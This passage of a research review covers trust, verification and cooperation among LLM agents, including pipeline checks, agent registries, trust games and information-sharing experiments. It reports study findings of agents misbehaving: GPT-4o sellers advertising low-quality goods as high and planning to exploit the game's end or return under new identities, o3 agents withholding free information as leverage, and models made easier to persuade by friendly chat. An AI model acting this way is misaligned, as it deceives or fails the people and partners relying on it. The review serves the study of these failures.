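The formula that Singh and Pawar propose for longer pipelines multiplies an error's chances of escaping each check. It gives 0.246 × 0.483 × 0.893 = 10.6 per cent for all three checks, but 23.1 per cent of errors escaped them. Errors that got past the first check usually got past the others too, so adding similar checks helps less than the formula predicts.

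The consistency score was lower because in 87 of 266 cases the check removed a false figure but the next agent failed to put in the right one, which left a gap. The evaluator that scored consistency didn't have the correct figures, so its scores couldn't reflect the reports' greater accuracy.

Every error in these experiments entered at the first stage, so the results favour the first check. But a check on the researcher's output will miss a mistake the analyst makes in its own calculation. An operator should therefore check each stage's new claims before the next stage builds on them. The researcher's figures can be checked against the filings, and the analyst's results by repeating the calculation. If there is money for only one check, it should usually come right after the stage that brings in the most facts.

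Errors can disappear as work passes from one agent to the next. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) ran 500 chains of agents using GPT-5.3, DeepSeek-V3 and Llama 3 70B. In chains of three, a score for unsupported or false claims fell from 0.422 after the first agent to 0.272 after the last, but factual accuracy also fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. These agents saw the original question and all earlier outputs, so each could reconsider the question, whereas the reviewer in the financial pipeline had only the finished text.

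A system can also check work without having the right answer. *Can Dependencies Induced by LLM-Agent Workflows Be Trusted?* (Yao, Song and colleagues, 2025) presents SeqCV, a system that compares different language models as the work proceeds. It accepts a short piece of output only if the models consistently support it. Otherwise it discards the piece and breaks the task into smaller parts. Its accuracy was up to 30 per cent higher than that of existing systems. The method should work less well on mistakes that all the models share.

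### Recording each handover

A record of each stage's work can show where an error began. *Traceability and Accountability in Role-Specialized Multi-Agent LLM Pipelines* (Barrak, 2025) tests this in pipelines with three roles. A planner proposes an answer to a multiple-choice question, an executor works on the question after seeing that answer, and a critic reviews the result.

In the plain version, each agent passed its answer on. In the accountable version, agents passed validated outputs in a fixed format, and the system recorded whether each stage had corrected or introduced an error. For example, if the executor corrected the planner's wrong answer and the critic then changed it to another wrong one, the system credited the executor with a repair and blamed the critic for the final mistake.

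The study used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and a Claude Sonnet model, identified as version 3.5 in one place and 4 in others. The table shows accuracy in six of the eight combinations, before and after the change to recorded handovers. AGIEval contains exam questions, PythonIO contains programming problems, and LogiQA contains logic problems.

| Planner, executor, critic | AGIEval (%) | PythonIO (%) | LogiQA (%) |
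|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o in all roles | 57 → 77 | 73 → 89 | 71 → 71 |
| Claude in all roles | 89 → 90 | 61 → 98 | 80 → 80 |
| Gemini in all roles | 92 → 94 | 99 → 99 | 81 → 85 |
| GPT-4o, Claude, Gemini | 81 → 91 | 99 → 99 | 80 → 81 |
| Gemini, Claude, GPT-4o | 87 → 92 | 72 → 99 | 81 → 84 |
| Claude, Gemini, Gemini | 91 → 90 | 99 → 98 | 83 → 83 |

The average gain across the eight combinations was 17 points on PythonIO, 4 on AGIEval and less than 2 on LogiQA. GPT-4o and Claude gained most on tests where their plain pipelines had done badly. Gemini had little room to improve on two of the three tests.

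Most of the improvement on PythonIO probably has a cause other than accountability, which Barrak credits for the gains. In the accountable pipelines, Claude was right 96 per cent of the time as planner, compared with 54 per cent when it answered the same questions alone. The planner goes first, so a better handover from another agent can't have helped it. Differences in the prompt or the answer format are a more likely explanation.

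The gains are not evidence of greater effort either, because the design did not reward or penalise agents for their records. The system assigned blame by comparing answers with the correct ones.

The operator can still use the record to decide which model to put first. On AGIEval, GPT-4o made errors as planner 40 per cent of the time, Claude 13 per cent and Gemini 7 per cent, which is a good reason to choose Gemini. Comparing the models at later stages is harder. As executor, Claude corrected an earlier error in 10 per cent of cases and Gemini in only 1 per cent, but of the two, only Claude ever followed GPT-4o, so it had more errors to correct.

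Barrak acknowledges that an operator seldom has the correct answers while a pipeline runs and would need tests or a separate verifier instead. The accountable pipelines also cost about two to three times as much as a single model. In the slower settings, the typical response time rose from about 2 seconds to between 20 and 25 seconds.

### A reward that makes effort worthwhile

Liang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Everyone Contributes!*, change the agents' rewards. In their system, MAC-SPGG, agents work on a task one after another. Each sees either the previous agent's output or all earlier outputs before producing its own. An evaluator then scores the contributions and the final result, and each agent's reward has four parts:

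- minus the cost of its own work
- plus an equal share of a reward for the group's score
- minus a penalty if the group's score falls short of a target
- plus a bonus proportional to its own score multiplied by the group's score

The bonus is the new part. It gives an agent more for its own good work, and most when the group also does well.

Suppose there are three agents. Each can skim, which adds 1 to the group's score, or work carefully, which adds 2 and costs the agent 1. Each agent receives 0.5 for every point of the group's score. Careful work earns the group 1.5 in total, which is more than it costs, but the agent that does it receives only 0.5. Now add a bonus of 0.2 × the agent's own score × the group's score, and leave out the penalty for simplicity. One agent's payoffs are as follows:

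| Combined score of the other two | Skim, no bonus | Careful, no bonus | Skim, with bonus | Careful, with bonus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 (both skim) | 1.5 | 1.0 | 2.1 | 2.6 |
| 3 (one skims) | 2.0 | 1.5 | 2.8 | 3.5 |
| 4 (neither skims) | 2.5 | 2.0 | 3.5 | 4.4 |

Skimming is always better without the bonus. The bonus makes careful work better whatever the other agents do, so the only equilibrium is for all three to work carefully.

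A smaller bonus can work when agents see earlier outputs. If the multiplier is 0.09 instead of 0.2, an agent gains from careful work only if at least one of the others also works carefully. If all three chose at the same time, none would gain by being the only careful one, so all three could go on skimming. When they work in sequence, the second agent knows that if it works carefully, the third will gain by doing the same. Even if the first agent skims, the second earns 2.40 by being careful and 1.77 by skimming. The first agent can predict all this, and it also earns more by being careful, 3.08 instead of 2.95.

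Liang and colleagues' theorem has limited significance because it applies only when each agent's share of an extra point in the group's score exceeds the cost of producing that point. If the agent's own score adds directly to the group's, careful work is then worthwhile even without the bonus. The theorem doesn't cover the example above, where the share is 0.5 and the cost is 1.

It also assumes that language models always contribute something, because they give some answer to every prompt. The blank outputs in ReMA suggest that they sometimes don't.

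In a calculation from an earlier version of the work, by Liang, Qu and colleagues (2025), three agents could each contribute between 0 and 1, and each agent's bonus depended on what the previous agent had contributed. The first agent had no predecessor and so no bonus. It contributed only 0.267, just enough to make effort worthwhile for the second agent, and the other two contributed 1 each. The 2026 bonus avoids this problem because it depends on the agent's own score and the group's, so it also rewards the first agent.

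### What the new reward achieved

Liang and colleagues trained a separate controller for each agent using reinforcement learning, which adjusts an agent's behaviour to earn more reward. The agents ran on three small models: Qwen3-8B, Llama 3.1 8B and SmolLM2-1.7B. The next table shows accuracy without and with the mechanism on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, and GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems.

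| Agents | What each agent sees | MMLU (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Three different models | Previous output | 72 → 78 | 79 → 93 |
| Three different models | All earlier outputs | 71 → 72 | 77 → 96 |
| Three Qwen3-8B agents | Previous output | 71 → 78 | 77 → 94 |
| Three Qwen3-8B agents | All earlier outputs | 68 → 80 | 74 → 95 |

A single Qwen3-8B agent given a few worked examples scored 92 per cent on GSM8K. Three such agents in sequence did much worse than one without the mechanism, and slightly better with it. Showing agents all the earlier outputs did not consistently work better than showing them only the last one.

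These gains don't show that the agents had been holding back, because training on a reward that includes a score for each agent's own work could also have made them better at the task. Training another group for just as long on the shared reward alone would show how much the individual score adds.

When SmolLM2, the smallest model, came last in the pipeline, accuracy on GSM8K was 61 to 72 per cent, compared with 90 to 96 per cent in every other order. All the agents had the same form of reward, so this gap probably reflects differences in ability.

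### What each design restores

Recording the handovers between agents lets the operator see whether the researcher or the writer introduced a false figure, but it doesn't by itself prevent another.

Checks between stages stop false figures whether the agent was careless or mistaken. They are less useful if the research agent reads only three of twenty documents and reports those accurately, because every figure it passes on is correct. To catch this, the operator would have to check for omissions, for example by requiring at least one finding from each document.

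MAC-SPGG restores the incentive to make an effort by changing what each agent gains from its own choice, as a contract does, so the researcher agent doesn't need agents downstream to reciprocate. It depends on an evaluator that can tell good work from bad. An evaluator that overlooks missing documents will reward the researcher agent for skimming.

A record and a check can also give an agent an incentive to work carefully if the operator attaches consequences to the results. Suppose the researcher gains a payoff of 1 by skimming, and a check detects skimming half the time. A penalty of more than 2 then makes careful work the better choice, provided the researcher can do it and the record shows who skimmed.

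## Trust in a partner and verification of a partner

A pipeline's operator can check every handover and penalise careless work. An agent that deals with other people's agents usually has less control, so it must decide how far to rely on work it hasn't fully checked. Economists measure this kind of trust with the trust game.

One player, the trustor, starts with $10 and can send any part of it to another player, the trustee. The experimenter triples the amount sent, and the trustee then returns as much as it likes. A selfish trustee returns nothing, so a trustor that expects a selfish partner sends nothing. The trustor profits from sending money only if the trustee returns more than a third of what it receives. The more the trustor sends, the more it can lose, so researchers use the amount sent as a measure of trust.

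A trustor might also send money out of generosity. To separate generosity from the expectation of a return, experimenters use the dictator game, in which the trustee can't return anything. The extra money sent in the trust game is the part that depends on expecting a return.

In *Can Large Language Model Agents Simulate Human Trust Behavior?*, Xie, Chen and colleagues (2024) had GPT-4 and several older or smaller models play both games as 53 invented people. GPT-4 sent an average of $6.90 in the trust game and $6.30 in the dictator game. People in earlier experiments averaged $6.00 and $3.60. Xie and colleagues concluded that GPT-4's trust closely resembles human trust. But the prospect of a return accounts for 40 per cent of what people sent and only 9 per cent of what GPT-4 sent, so most of GPT-4's apparent trust looks like generosity.

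### Stated trust and actual reliance

An experimenter could also ask an agent whether it trusts its partner. In *Building and Measuring Trust between Large Language Models*, Buyl, Fettach and colleagues compared agents' answers to this question with two tests of behaviour. They used GPT-4o, Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek-V3, each paired with a copy of itself.

The researchers tried 24 ways of building trust. Some were short friendly conversations, either generated by the models or written in advance. Others were standing instructions that described the partner as, for example, a long-time collaborator. None gave the trustor any evidence that its partner had done good work.

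They then measured trust in three ways. The first was an 18-question scale that psychologists use for close relationships. The second was 36 investment games like the trust game, with budgets of $10, $1,000 and $100,000. In the third, the partner argued against the trustor's usual answer to a question, and the researchers recorded whether the trustor changed its mind. The questions included 434 contentious yes-or-no ones and 1,225 comparisons between politicians.

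The friendly conversations generated by the models made them much easier to persuade. On the yes-or-no questions, the share of changed answers rose by 16 to 18 percentage points, even though the partner's argument was the same. Combining conversation with trusting instructions raised it by 17 to 25 points. But in the two larger games, the change in the share of the budget invested after the conversations ranged from −10 to +6 points. An operator who tested the agents only with investment games could easily miss how much easier they had become to manipulate.

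Methods that raised one measure of trust generally didn't raise the others. Of the 21 correlations between different types of measure, 20 were negative, though most were close to zero. The strongest, at −0.54, was between stated faith in the partner and investment in the $1,000 games.

These correlations compare the 24 methods, with results averaged over the three models. They show that a method can raise an agent's stated trust without making it more willing to risk money, but not that an agent that reports more trust relies on its partner less. Buyl and colleagues suspect that the models' stated trust partly reflects a tendency to agree with whoever is talking to them. An operator would learn more by having a friendly partner make a false claim and seeing whether the agent accepts it.

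### Knowing which partner to distrust

Trust based on conduct should be more useful than trust based on small talk. Sarker, Choudhury and colleagues (2026), in *Knowing Whom to Trust is not Enough*, tested this in negotiations among five agents. The agents in each game had to settle five issues, such as the budget and location of a project, and a deal needed four of the five votes. One agent secretly aimed to make the talks fail and gave plausible reasons for rejecting deals.

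The same agents played 20 games with different projects. After each game they read the transcript and gave every partner a trust score between 0 and 1. They carried only these scores into the next game. The researchers compared three ways of scoring:

- The agent counted each partner's good and bad acts, and a formula turned the counts into a score.
- The agent applied a fixed list of measures, such as how often a partner's vote had blocked a deal.
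- The agent chose its own criteria.

The main analysis covers Gemini 2.5 Flash and Grok 4.1 Fast. In the harder of two settings, the honest agents ranked the saboteur last in 82.5 to 100 per cent of their assessments by the fifth game. But showing agents the scores did not significantly raise the share of games that ended in a deal unless the prompt also explained how to use the scores when proposing and voting.

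The table gives the percentage of Grok 4.1 Fast games in the easier setting that ended in a deal. Without trust scores, 45.5 per cent did. In the last column, agents received the guidance along with scores that agents without guidance had produced.

| Method of scoring | Scores only | Scores and guidance | Guidance with scores from the first column |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counts of good and bad acts | 35.5 | 68.5 | 66.0 |
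| Fixed list of measures | 37.0 | 58.0 | 65.0 |
| Agent's own criteria | 45.0 | 68.5 | 61.5 |

The last column shows that the agents already had useful scores but weren't using them well. The guidance worked well only with informative scores. Agents reached a deal in 49.0 per cent of games when every score was fixed at 0.5, and in 55.5 per cent when scores were random.

The voting rule helps explain why identifying the saboteur was not enough. If the saboteur votes against a deal, it passes only if all four honest agents accept it. Every game had a deal that was better for each of them than no deal. Yet some agents, hoping for a better offer, rejected acceptable ones from partners they trusted. Others expected the saboteur's vote to block the deal, although it could pass without that vote.

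Guidance did little for Gemini 2.5 Flash, although the model identified the saboteur even more reliably than Grok when it used its own criteria. DeepSeek-V4-Flash and GPT-5.4 Mini had little room to improve, because they reached a deal in about 95 per cent of games without any trust scores. The gap between knowing whom to trust and using that knowledge may therefore matter mainly for models that otherwise struggle to agree.

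### When a check is worth its cost

An agent can also check its partner. Suppose agent A is deciding whether to use a piece of code from agent B. A could verify four things:

- **Identity:** whether this is the B that it dealt with before.
- **Past record:** how B has treated other agents.
- **Output:** whether the code works.
- **Decision rule:** how B chooses what to do, including how it would respond to A.

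One of the variants of the trust game that Xie and colleagues used has payoffs that show when a check is worthwhile. Relying on the partner gains 5 if the partner proves trustworthy and loses 2 if it doesn't, while declining gains nothing. Let p be the chance that B's code is sound. Using it unchecked is worth 5p − 2(1 − p), which is positive if p is above 2/7, or about 29 per cent. If A first runs a perfect test at a cost of k, and uses the code only if it passes, it can expect 5p − k. With k = 0.5, the payoffs are these:

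| Chance that the code is sound (%) | Use it unchecked | Check it first | Best choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | −1.65 | −0.25 | Decline |
| 20 | −0.60 | 0.50 | Check |
| 50 | 1.50 | 2.00 | Check |
| 75 | 3.25 | 3.25 | Either |
| 90 | 4.30 | 4.00 | Use unchecked |

A does better by checking B's code than by using it unchecked if k is less than 2(1 − p), the loss A can expect from bad code. The more reason A has to trust B, the smaller k must be for checking to be worthwhile. B's identity and past record help A estimate p, but the estimate matters less if A tests the output.

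### Verifying identity

*ERC-8004* (De Rossi, Crapis and Ellis, 2025) is a proposed standard that gives agents lasting identifiers through the Ethereum blockchain, a public ledger that no single company controls. The first draft, published in August 2025, describes three registries, for identity, reputation and validation.

In the identity registry, each agent has a numbered token that points to a file with its name, a description and the addresses where others can reach it. Another agent can check which account controls the token to confirm that it is dealing with the same registered agent as last month. This makes direct reciprocity possible between agents from different companies and lets others link a reputation to a particular agent.

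The token doesn't show which model the agent runs on or who wrote its instructions. The token's owner can change the model and the instructions, or transfer the token to someone else. A dishonest operator could therefore buy an agent with a good record and use that record to cheat its next few partners. According to Ethereum, registration can't guarantee that an agent's advertised capabilities work or are harmless.

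Another problem arises when agents can easily replace their identities. With b = 3 and c = 1, an agent saves 1 unit of payoff each time it refuses to help a partner. If getting a new identity reduces its payoff by less than 1 and other agents treat newcomers well, the agent does best by refusing and then returning under a new name. Agents can protect themselves by offering newcomers less, but this also hurts honest newcomers.

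In *Can Trustless Agents Be Trusted?*, Xiong, Li and colleagues (2026) examined all agent registrations on the blockchains Ethereum, BNB Smart Chain and Base up to 13 May 2026. They found about 173,000 registered agents, but few looked ready for use. Only 3 per cent of those on Ethereum, 4 per cent on BNB Smart Chain and 15 per cent on Base had a valid file with at least one service address. On Ethereum, 1 per cent of account holders owned 58.5 per cent of the agents. A large number of registrations is therefore weak evidence of a large number of independent agents.

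### Verifying a past record

The reputation registry lets clients publish ratings of agents they have dealt with. Agent A can use these ratings to check, at almost no cost, how agent B has treated others. Reputation-based reciprocity depends on this information.

In the original design, an agent had to authorise a client before the client could rate it. This limited spam, but an agent could withhold authorisation from clients likely to complain. In the version that Xiong and colleagues studied, an agent's owner and operators can't rate it from their registered accounts. But one person can open many other accounts and post ratings from them, which is known as a Sybil attack. Xiong and colleagues looked for coordinated reviewers of this kind.

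| | Ethereum | BNB Smart Chain | Base |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reviewers flagged as coordinated (%) | 73.5 | 59.2 | 90.6 |
| Rated agents left with no feedback once their ratings are removed (%) | 15.8 | 77.9 | 86.8 |
| Typical cost of posting a rating (US cents) | 5.5 | 0.42 | 0.27 |

A self-interested agent buys a fake rating whenever it costs less than earning a real one, for example when a fake rating costs 5.5 cents and careful work costs a dollar of computation. The record then shows which agents were willing to pay for ratings and is no longer evidence of good work. *AgentValve* (2026) reports that one maximum rating is enough to lift the typical rated agent above a score of 90 on all three blockchains.

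The standard lets reviewers attach proof of payment, but *AgentValve* reports that more than 98 per cent of ratings include neither a declared payment proof nor a link to a task. Even if the standard required proof, an owner could pay one of its accounts from another and get the money back, so the fake rating would cost only the transaction fees.

Ethereum suggests filtering ratings by reviewer. This works if A already knows some reliable reviewers, but A must decide which reviewers to trust before it can decide whether to trust B. *AgentValve* takes a related approach by limiting how much trust honest agents extend to any part of the network. An attacker who creates a hundred accounts that praise one another can't get more trust from honest agents than they had already extended to that part of the network.

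Even honest ratings can be hard to combine. Reviewers may rate different things, such as a service's uptime or its success rate, so an average of their scores may mean very little.

### Verifying the output

If A can test the code itself, it has less need to know who wrote it. The validation registry is for cases where A can't easily test it. An agent asks a validator to examine its work, and the validator posts a result from 0 to 100. The validator might run the job again after putting down a deposit that it loses if it cheats. It might also check a cryptographic proof or a certificate from secure hardware.

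Running a job again roughly doubles its cost and can miss errors, because a validator that uses the same model as the original agent may make the same mistake. A proof that a certain program produced an answer doesn't show that the answer is right. Little is known about how well the registry works in practice. Xiong and colleagues found no confirmed deployment on the three blockchains by May 2026, and *A dataset of early blockchain-registered AI agents on Ethereum* (2026) describes the registry as not yet meaningfully populated.

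Checks between pipeline stages can catch a bad output before another agent builds on it. In many sales, however, the buyer learns the quality only after paying. In *Strategic Exploitation in LLM Agent Markets*, Lei, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) simulated such a market, called TruthMarketTwin, with GPT-4o agents as sellers and buyers. Sellers knew the quality of their goods, but before buying, buyers saw only the advertised quality, a fixed price and the seller's past ratings.

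In some runs, sellers could also attach a warrant to a product, which is a deposit the seller loses if a buyer successfully challenges the advertisement. The deposit on a high-quality product was $8, and a challenge cost the buyer $1. The table shows the seller's profit per unit.

| What the seller does | Without a successful challenge ($) | With a successful challenge ($) |
|---|---|---|
| Sells high quality, honestly advertised | 4 | – |
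| Sells low quality, honestly advertised | 1 | – |
| Sells low quality, advertised as high | 6 | −2 |

If a buyer challenges with probability x, a warranted lie earns the seller 6 − 8x on average. Selling high quality honestly earns the seller more if x is above one quarter. Buyers have a strong incentive to challenge, because a deceived buyer loses $4 on the purchase and gains $7 from a challenge.

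However, warrants are optional, and a seller who lies without one still earns $6. The system therefore depends on buyers being suspicious of claims of high quality that come without a warrant. An honest seller can offer one at no expected cost, so its absence suggests the seller is lying.

The next table gives averages over five runs.

| | Ratings only | Ratings and warrants |
|---|---|---|
| Sellers' profit ($) | 1,234 | 1,625 |
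| Buyers' net benefit ($) | 776 | 1,485 |
| Sales | 357 | 462 |
| Sales of misrepresented goods | 45.8 | 14.0 |

Warrants cut the share of sales involving misrepresented goods from about 13 to 3 per cent, and both sides earned more. Some sellers still lied despite the incentive to be honest.

Lei and colleagues also asked the sellers about their plans before they acted. With ratings alone, every seller's answers showed an intention to exploit the end of the game, when bad ratings could no longer hurt it. About 63 per cent of answers showed an intention to return under a new identity, which is the weakness of reputation systems where names are easy to replace. The questions may have suggested some of these plans, so the percentages are probably better evidence of what GPT-4o can plan than of what it would do unprompted.

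In further runs, Lei and colleagues let sellers exchange messages and added news of higher fees, a price war or financial trouble. With ratings alone, sales of misrepresented goods averaged only 7 to 10 per run, fewer than with warrants in the main experiment. Something about the messages made sellers more honest, even though the news was meant to tempt them to cheat. With warrants, the figures were 0 under higher fees, 1 under financial trouble and 8 in the price war. They attribute the price-war result to thinner profit margins. But the platform set the prices, and the pressure came through the messages, so the sellers' actual margins apparently didn't change.

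### Programs that read each other

An agent can use a record to check a partner's past behavior and a test to check the partner's finished work. If the agent could read the rule its partner will use to decide, the two could cooperate even in a single meeting with no record.

In 2004, the economist and computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz analysed a version of the prisoner's dilemma in which each player submits a program, and each program can read the other's text before it chooses. Suppose both players submit this program: "If the other program's text is identical to mine, help. Otherwise, withhold."

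Both programs help, and with b = 3 and c = 1 each player gets 2. If A's owner submits anything else, B's program reads a different text and withholds. A then gets 0 if it withholds and −1 if it helps. Neither owner can gain by changing its program, so mutual help is an equilibrium of a game played once. Mutual withholding is also an equilibrium, as it is in repeated play.

The rule is fragile because one extra space in either program stops both from helping. A more flexible program could simulate its partner's program and do whatever the simulation does. Two such programs would simulate each other forever, so Caspar Oesterheld proposed in 2019 that, with some probability e, each should help without running the simulation. Two programs with this change always help each other, because the chain of simulations eventually reaches a program that helps without simulating its partner, and every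 program before it in the chain then helps too.

Against this program, a partner that always helps gets b − c. A partner that always withholds gets eb, since the program helps it only when it doesn't look. Helping is therefore at least as good if

(1 − e)b ≥ c

This is the condition for tit-for-tat with 1 − e in place of the continuation probability w. The program responds to its partner's simulated choice as tit-for-tat responds to the partner's choice in the previous round. With b = 3 and c = 1, e can be as high as two thirds. A low e makes the program harder to exploit but lengthens the chain of simulations. At e = 0.1, a meeting takes about ten runs on average.

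Language-model agents are harder to read than these programs. Reading a model's billions of weights won't reveal what an agent will decide, and providers of closed models don't publish them. A could ask to run a copy of B with B's instructions, but B's owner may not want to reveal them. If B bargains for its owner, for example, the instructions might include the highest price the owner will pay. A would also need evidence that the copy it tested is the version that will make the actual decision. Secure hardware that certifies which program is running could provide some of that evidence.

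### Similarity as a substitute for reading the rule

Two agents running on the same model may decide similarly even if neither can read the other's instructions. In *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?*, Kundu, Tewolde and colleagues (2026) tested whether models cooperate with partners they believe are similar to them. They gave nine models a one-shot prisoner's dilemma and a similarity score between 0 and 100 per cent, and sampled each decision ten times.

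Suppose A thinks that B will make the same choice as A with probability s, and will otherwise withhold. If A helps, it expects sb − c. If A withholds, so does B, and A gets 0. Helping looks better if

s > c/b

Kundu and colleagues derive the same threshold, which is one half in their version of the game, from a more general theory of equilibrium among similar agents. If A instead assumes that a dissimilar partner does the opposite of A, the threshold rises to (b + c)/2b, which is three quarters in this game. Both assumptions appeared in the models' written reasoning, though the second was less common.

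Without a score, every model except GPT-4o defected essentially every time. The table shows how they responded to scores.

| Models | Response to a higher score |
|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash, Grok 4.20, DeepSeek V4 Pro, Kimi K2.6, Gemma 4 31B, Qwen 3.5 27B | Rose from no cooperation at 0 per cent to full cooperation, which they reached at scores between 60 and 80 per cent |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Peaked at 70 per cent cooperation at a score of 80 per cent, then fell to none |
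| GPT-4o | Chose largely at random and cooperated slightly more as the score rose |
| GPT-5.4 Mini | Always defected |

The six models in the first row behaved roughly in line with the thresholds of one half and three quarters. Whether they reasoned well is disputed. According to causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about, A should defect even if the score is 100 per cent, because A's choice doesn't cause B's. GPT-5.4 Mini tended to reason this way. According to evidential decision theory, A should cooperate, because A's choice is evidence about what B will do. The dispute doesn't arise for programs that read each other, because changing A's program changes what B's program does.

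Kundu and colleagues then told the models where the score came from. Some scores came from moral dilemmas, personality tests, difficult exam questions or problems in decision theory. Others came from irrelevant comparisons of random coin tosses or die rolls. The source made little difference overall. Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated more as the score rose, even when it reflected only chance. DeepSeek V4 Pro and Gemma 4 31B mostly ignored the random scores, but when the score was 100 per cent, DeepSeek still cooperated about 25 per cent of the time and Gemma about 67 per cent.

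Anyone who can set the score could therefore induce some models to cooperate. Even a score measured from real answers can mislead, because two agents may agree on other questions but differ on whether to cooperate. When the researchers measured similarity this way, most scores were between 62 and 99 per cent, including those for pairs with GPT-5.4 Mini. Yet when told of a high score, Gemini 3 Flash would usually cooperate and GPT-5.4 Mini would defect.

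Models were also poor judges of how similar they were to one another. Their answers to the difficult exam questions differed so much that a similarity score based on agreement led to almost universal defection. When the models read one another's answers and explanations, they gave much higher scores and cooperated more than half the time. They apparently mistook a familiar style of reasoning for similar behaviour.

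The best test of a decision rule would use decisions like the one at stake. A could watch a copy of B play the same game against a copy of A, with the same instructions and payoffs. This takes more work than using a score from a standard test, but it would immediately expose how GPT-5.4 Mini decides.

### Whether checking builds trust

Sociologists have asked whether safeguards between people increase or reduce their trust in each other. An experiment in *Risk and trust in social exchange* (Molm, Takahashi and Peterson, 2000) compared negotiated exchange, in which partners agree on terms before they act, with reciprocal exchange, in which each gives without knowing whether the other will give anything back. Reciprocal exchange produced stronger trust and emotional commitment to the partner. Signs that a partner was trustworthy also had more effect on trust in reciprocal exchange.

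This is because people learn little about a partner's character when the partner has no opportunity to cheat. The same applies to the two code reviewers. Suppose B thinks A is equally likely to be an agent that always reviews carefully or an opportunist that does so only 20 per cent of the time unless a penalty forces it to do better. If a contract heavily penalises skimming, both types review carefully, and B's estimate that A is the careful type stays at 50 per cent however many good reviews it sees. Without the contract, one careful review raises the estimate to 83 per cent and a second raises it to 96 per cent.

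Checks and penalties therefore affect trust differently. A check lets B see what A did, so it can build trust. A penalty gives B a reason to rely on A's work but makes A's good conduct weaker evidence of A's character. The warrants in TruthMarketTwin combine the two. Buyers bought more when warrants were available, but a buyer with a warrant had little to lose, so the extra sales don't show that buyers trusted the sellers' character. If the platform withdrew the warrants, buyers would still know little about which sellers would stay honest.

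Replacing trust is often better than building it, especially between agents that will meet only once. Building trust is more useful in a long partnership, where each check adds to the cost. In the earlier example, a check that costs 0.5 stops being worthwhile once the chance of sound work passes 75 per cent. B passes that point after one good review if there is no contract, but never passes it if there is a contract. If A is an opportunist and learns that B has stopped checking, it can start to skim, so B should keep checking at times that A can't predict.

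Molm and colleagues studied people, and their result may not carry over to language models. Agents may have nothing like emotional commitment, and Buyl and colleagues' models became easier to persuade after a friendly chat that carried no risk. An experimenter could test whether the result carries over by having two groups of agents play the same repeated game, one with a binding contract and one without. Both groups would then play a trust game with the same partners and no contract. If agents learn from risk as people do, the group that first played without a contract should send more than the other group to partners that had treated them well.

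## Help given with no prospect of return

Repeated meetings, reputations and contracts give an agent a selfish reason to help, but some agents seem to help without one. GPT-4o Mini almost always gave in ALIGN, however little the future counted, and some small models in SODE kept cooperating with partners that exploited them. If most help between AI agents is given without a selfish reason, reciprocity explains little of their cooperation, and operators need not worry much about whether partners can repay each other.

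### A test for unconditional help

An experimenter can change one fact about an agent's partner at a time and see whether the agent helps less. Unconditional help should stay the same after each change, while direct and indirect reciprocity each respond differently.

| Change | Direct reciprocity | Reputation-based | Pay-it-forward | Unconditional help |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The partner cannot repay | Falls | Stays, if others are watching | Stays | Stays |
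| The agent cannot recognise the partner | Falls | Falls | Stays | Stays |
| The partner has defected | Falls, if the agent was the victim | Falls, if the agent knows | Falls, if the agent was the victim | Stays |

Removing only the partner's ability to return help can give misleading results, because an agent that still helps may be protecting its reputation or passing on help it received earlier.

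Help given without expecting a return may still depend on its cost, c. An agent that gives its partner's payoff some weight, but less than its own, helps less as c rises.

Few models pass the part of the test that involves defection. In Affonso's study, no model cooperated more than about a quarter of the time after a partner defected. Nearly all the models in CoopEval defected when they could expect nothing in return, though they may only have been following the instruction to maximise their own points.

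### When helping is free

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?* uses a prompt with the opposite instruction, telling every agent to cooperate and maximise the group's total revenue. It also removes the cost of helping. Ten agents running on the same model work for 20 rounds, and each always has two tasks. A task needs four pieces of information, most of which other agents hold. A public directory shows who has each piece. An agent can request pieces, send copies of its own and submit finished tasks, all without limit or charge. Each task earns $10,000 for the agent that submits it.

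With c = 0, even slight concern for the group is enough reason to send a piece, and an agent that cares only about its own revenue loses nothing by sending it. If every agent requests what it needs, answers every request and submits at once, each task takes two rounds, so the group should finish about 10 × 2 × 10 = 200 tasks. A simple program that followed this policy finished 204.

The study tested eight models from 2025, with five runs each. It automated one side of the exchange at a time to separate agents that could not do the work from agents that did not share. When the system made all the requests, a shortfall should come from agents failing to send what was requested. When the system answered all the requests, a shortfall should come from agents failing to ask for what they needed or to submit their work.

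They also tried two remedies. One was a three-step protocol: request everything you need, send what others request, and submit as soon as you can. The other was a $1,000 bonus for each piece sent. The table shows tasks completed as a percentage of the program's total. The last two columns are calculated from the reported gains.

| Model | Ordinary runs | Requests automated | Sending automated | Protocol | Bonus |
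|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79 | 99 | 89 | 81 | 80 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 65 | 91 | 80 | 69 | 62 |
| o3-mini | 50 | 17 | 92 | 63 | 60 |
| DeepSeek R1 | 46 | 71 | 76 | 82 | 67 |
| GPT-5 Mini | 39 | 19 | 95 | 77 | 67 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 31 | 86 | 26 | 37 | 33 |
| o3 | 17 | 15 | 95 | 31 | 49 |
| GPT-4.1 Mini | 6 | 30 | 14 | 10 | 7 |

Gemini 2.5 Flash is the clearest case of inability. Its agents sent readily, but they finished only 26 per cent of the possible tasks even when the system answered every request. A protocol suits such a model because it breaks a general goal into steps, whereas a bonus for sending rewards what the model already does.

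OpenAI's o3 is the clearest case of unwillingness. It did almost perfectly when the system did the sending, but very badly when the agents had to do it. Without a bonus, a sender earns the same whether or not it shares. Even a small bonus makes sharing more profitable, and with one, o3's output nearly tripled.

The two remedies don't separate the models neatly. GPT-5 Mini was fully able to do the work, yet it gained more from the protocol than from the bonus. The protocol also included an explicit instruction to send what others requested, which seems to have stopped much of GPT-5 Mini's withholding.

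The result for o3-mini is harder to explain. In ordinary runs it sent about 95 truthful answers for every 100 requests, but its output fell by two thirds when the system took over making requests. A general unwillingness to share would have reduced its output in both conditions. The system requested every missing piece in every round and may have overwhelmed the agents, so the figures in that column may not measure willingness alone.

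The agents' private notes support the diagnosis for o3. About 39 per cent of o3's notes contained explicit plans to withhold information or use it as leverage, compared with none for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Sonnet 4. One o3 agent described a piece of information as "a great bargaining chip". It treated a free exchange as a trade in which it should not give anything away before receiving something.

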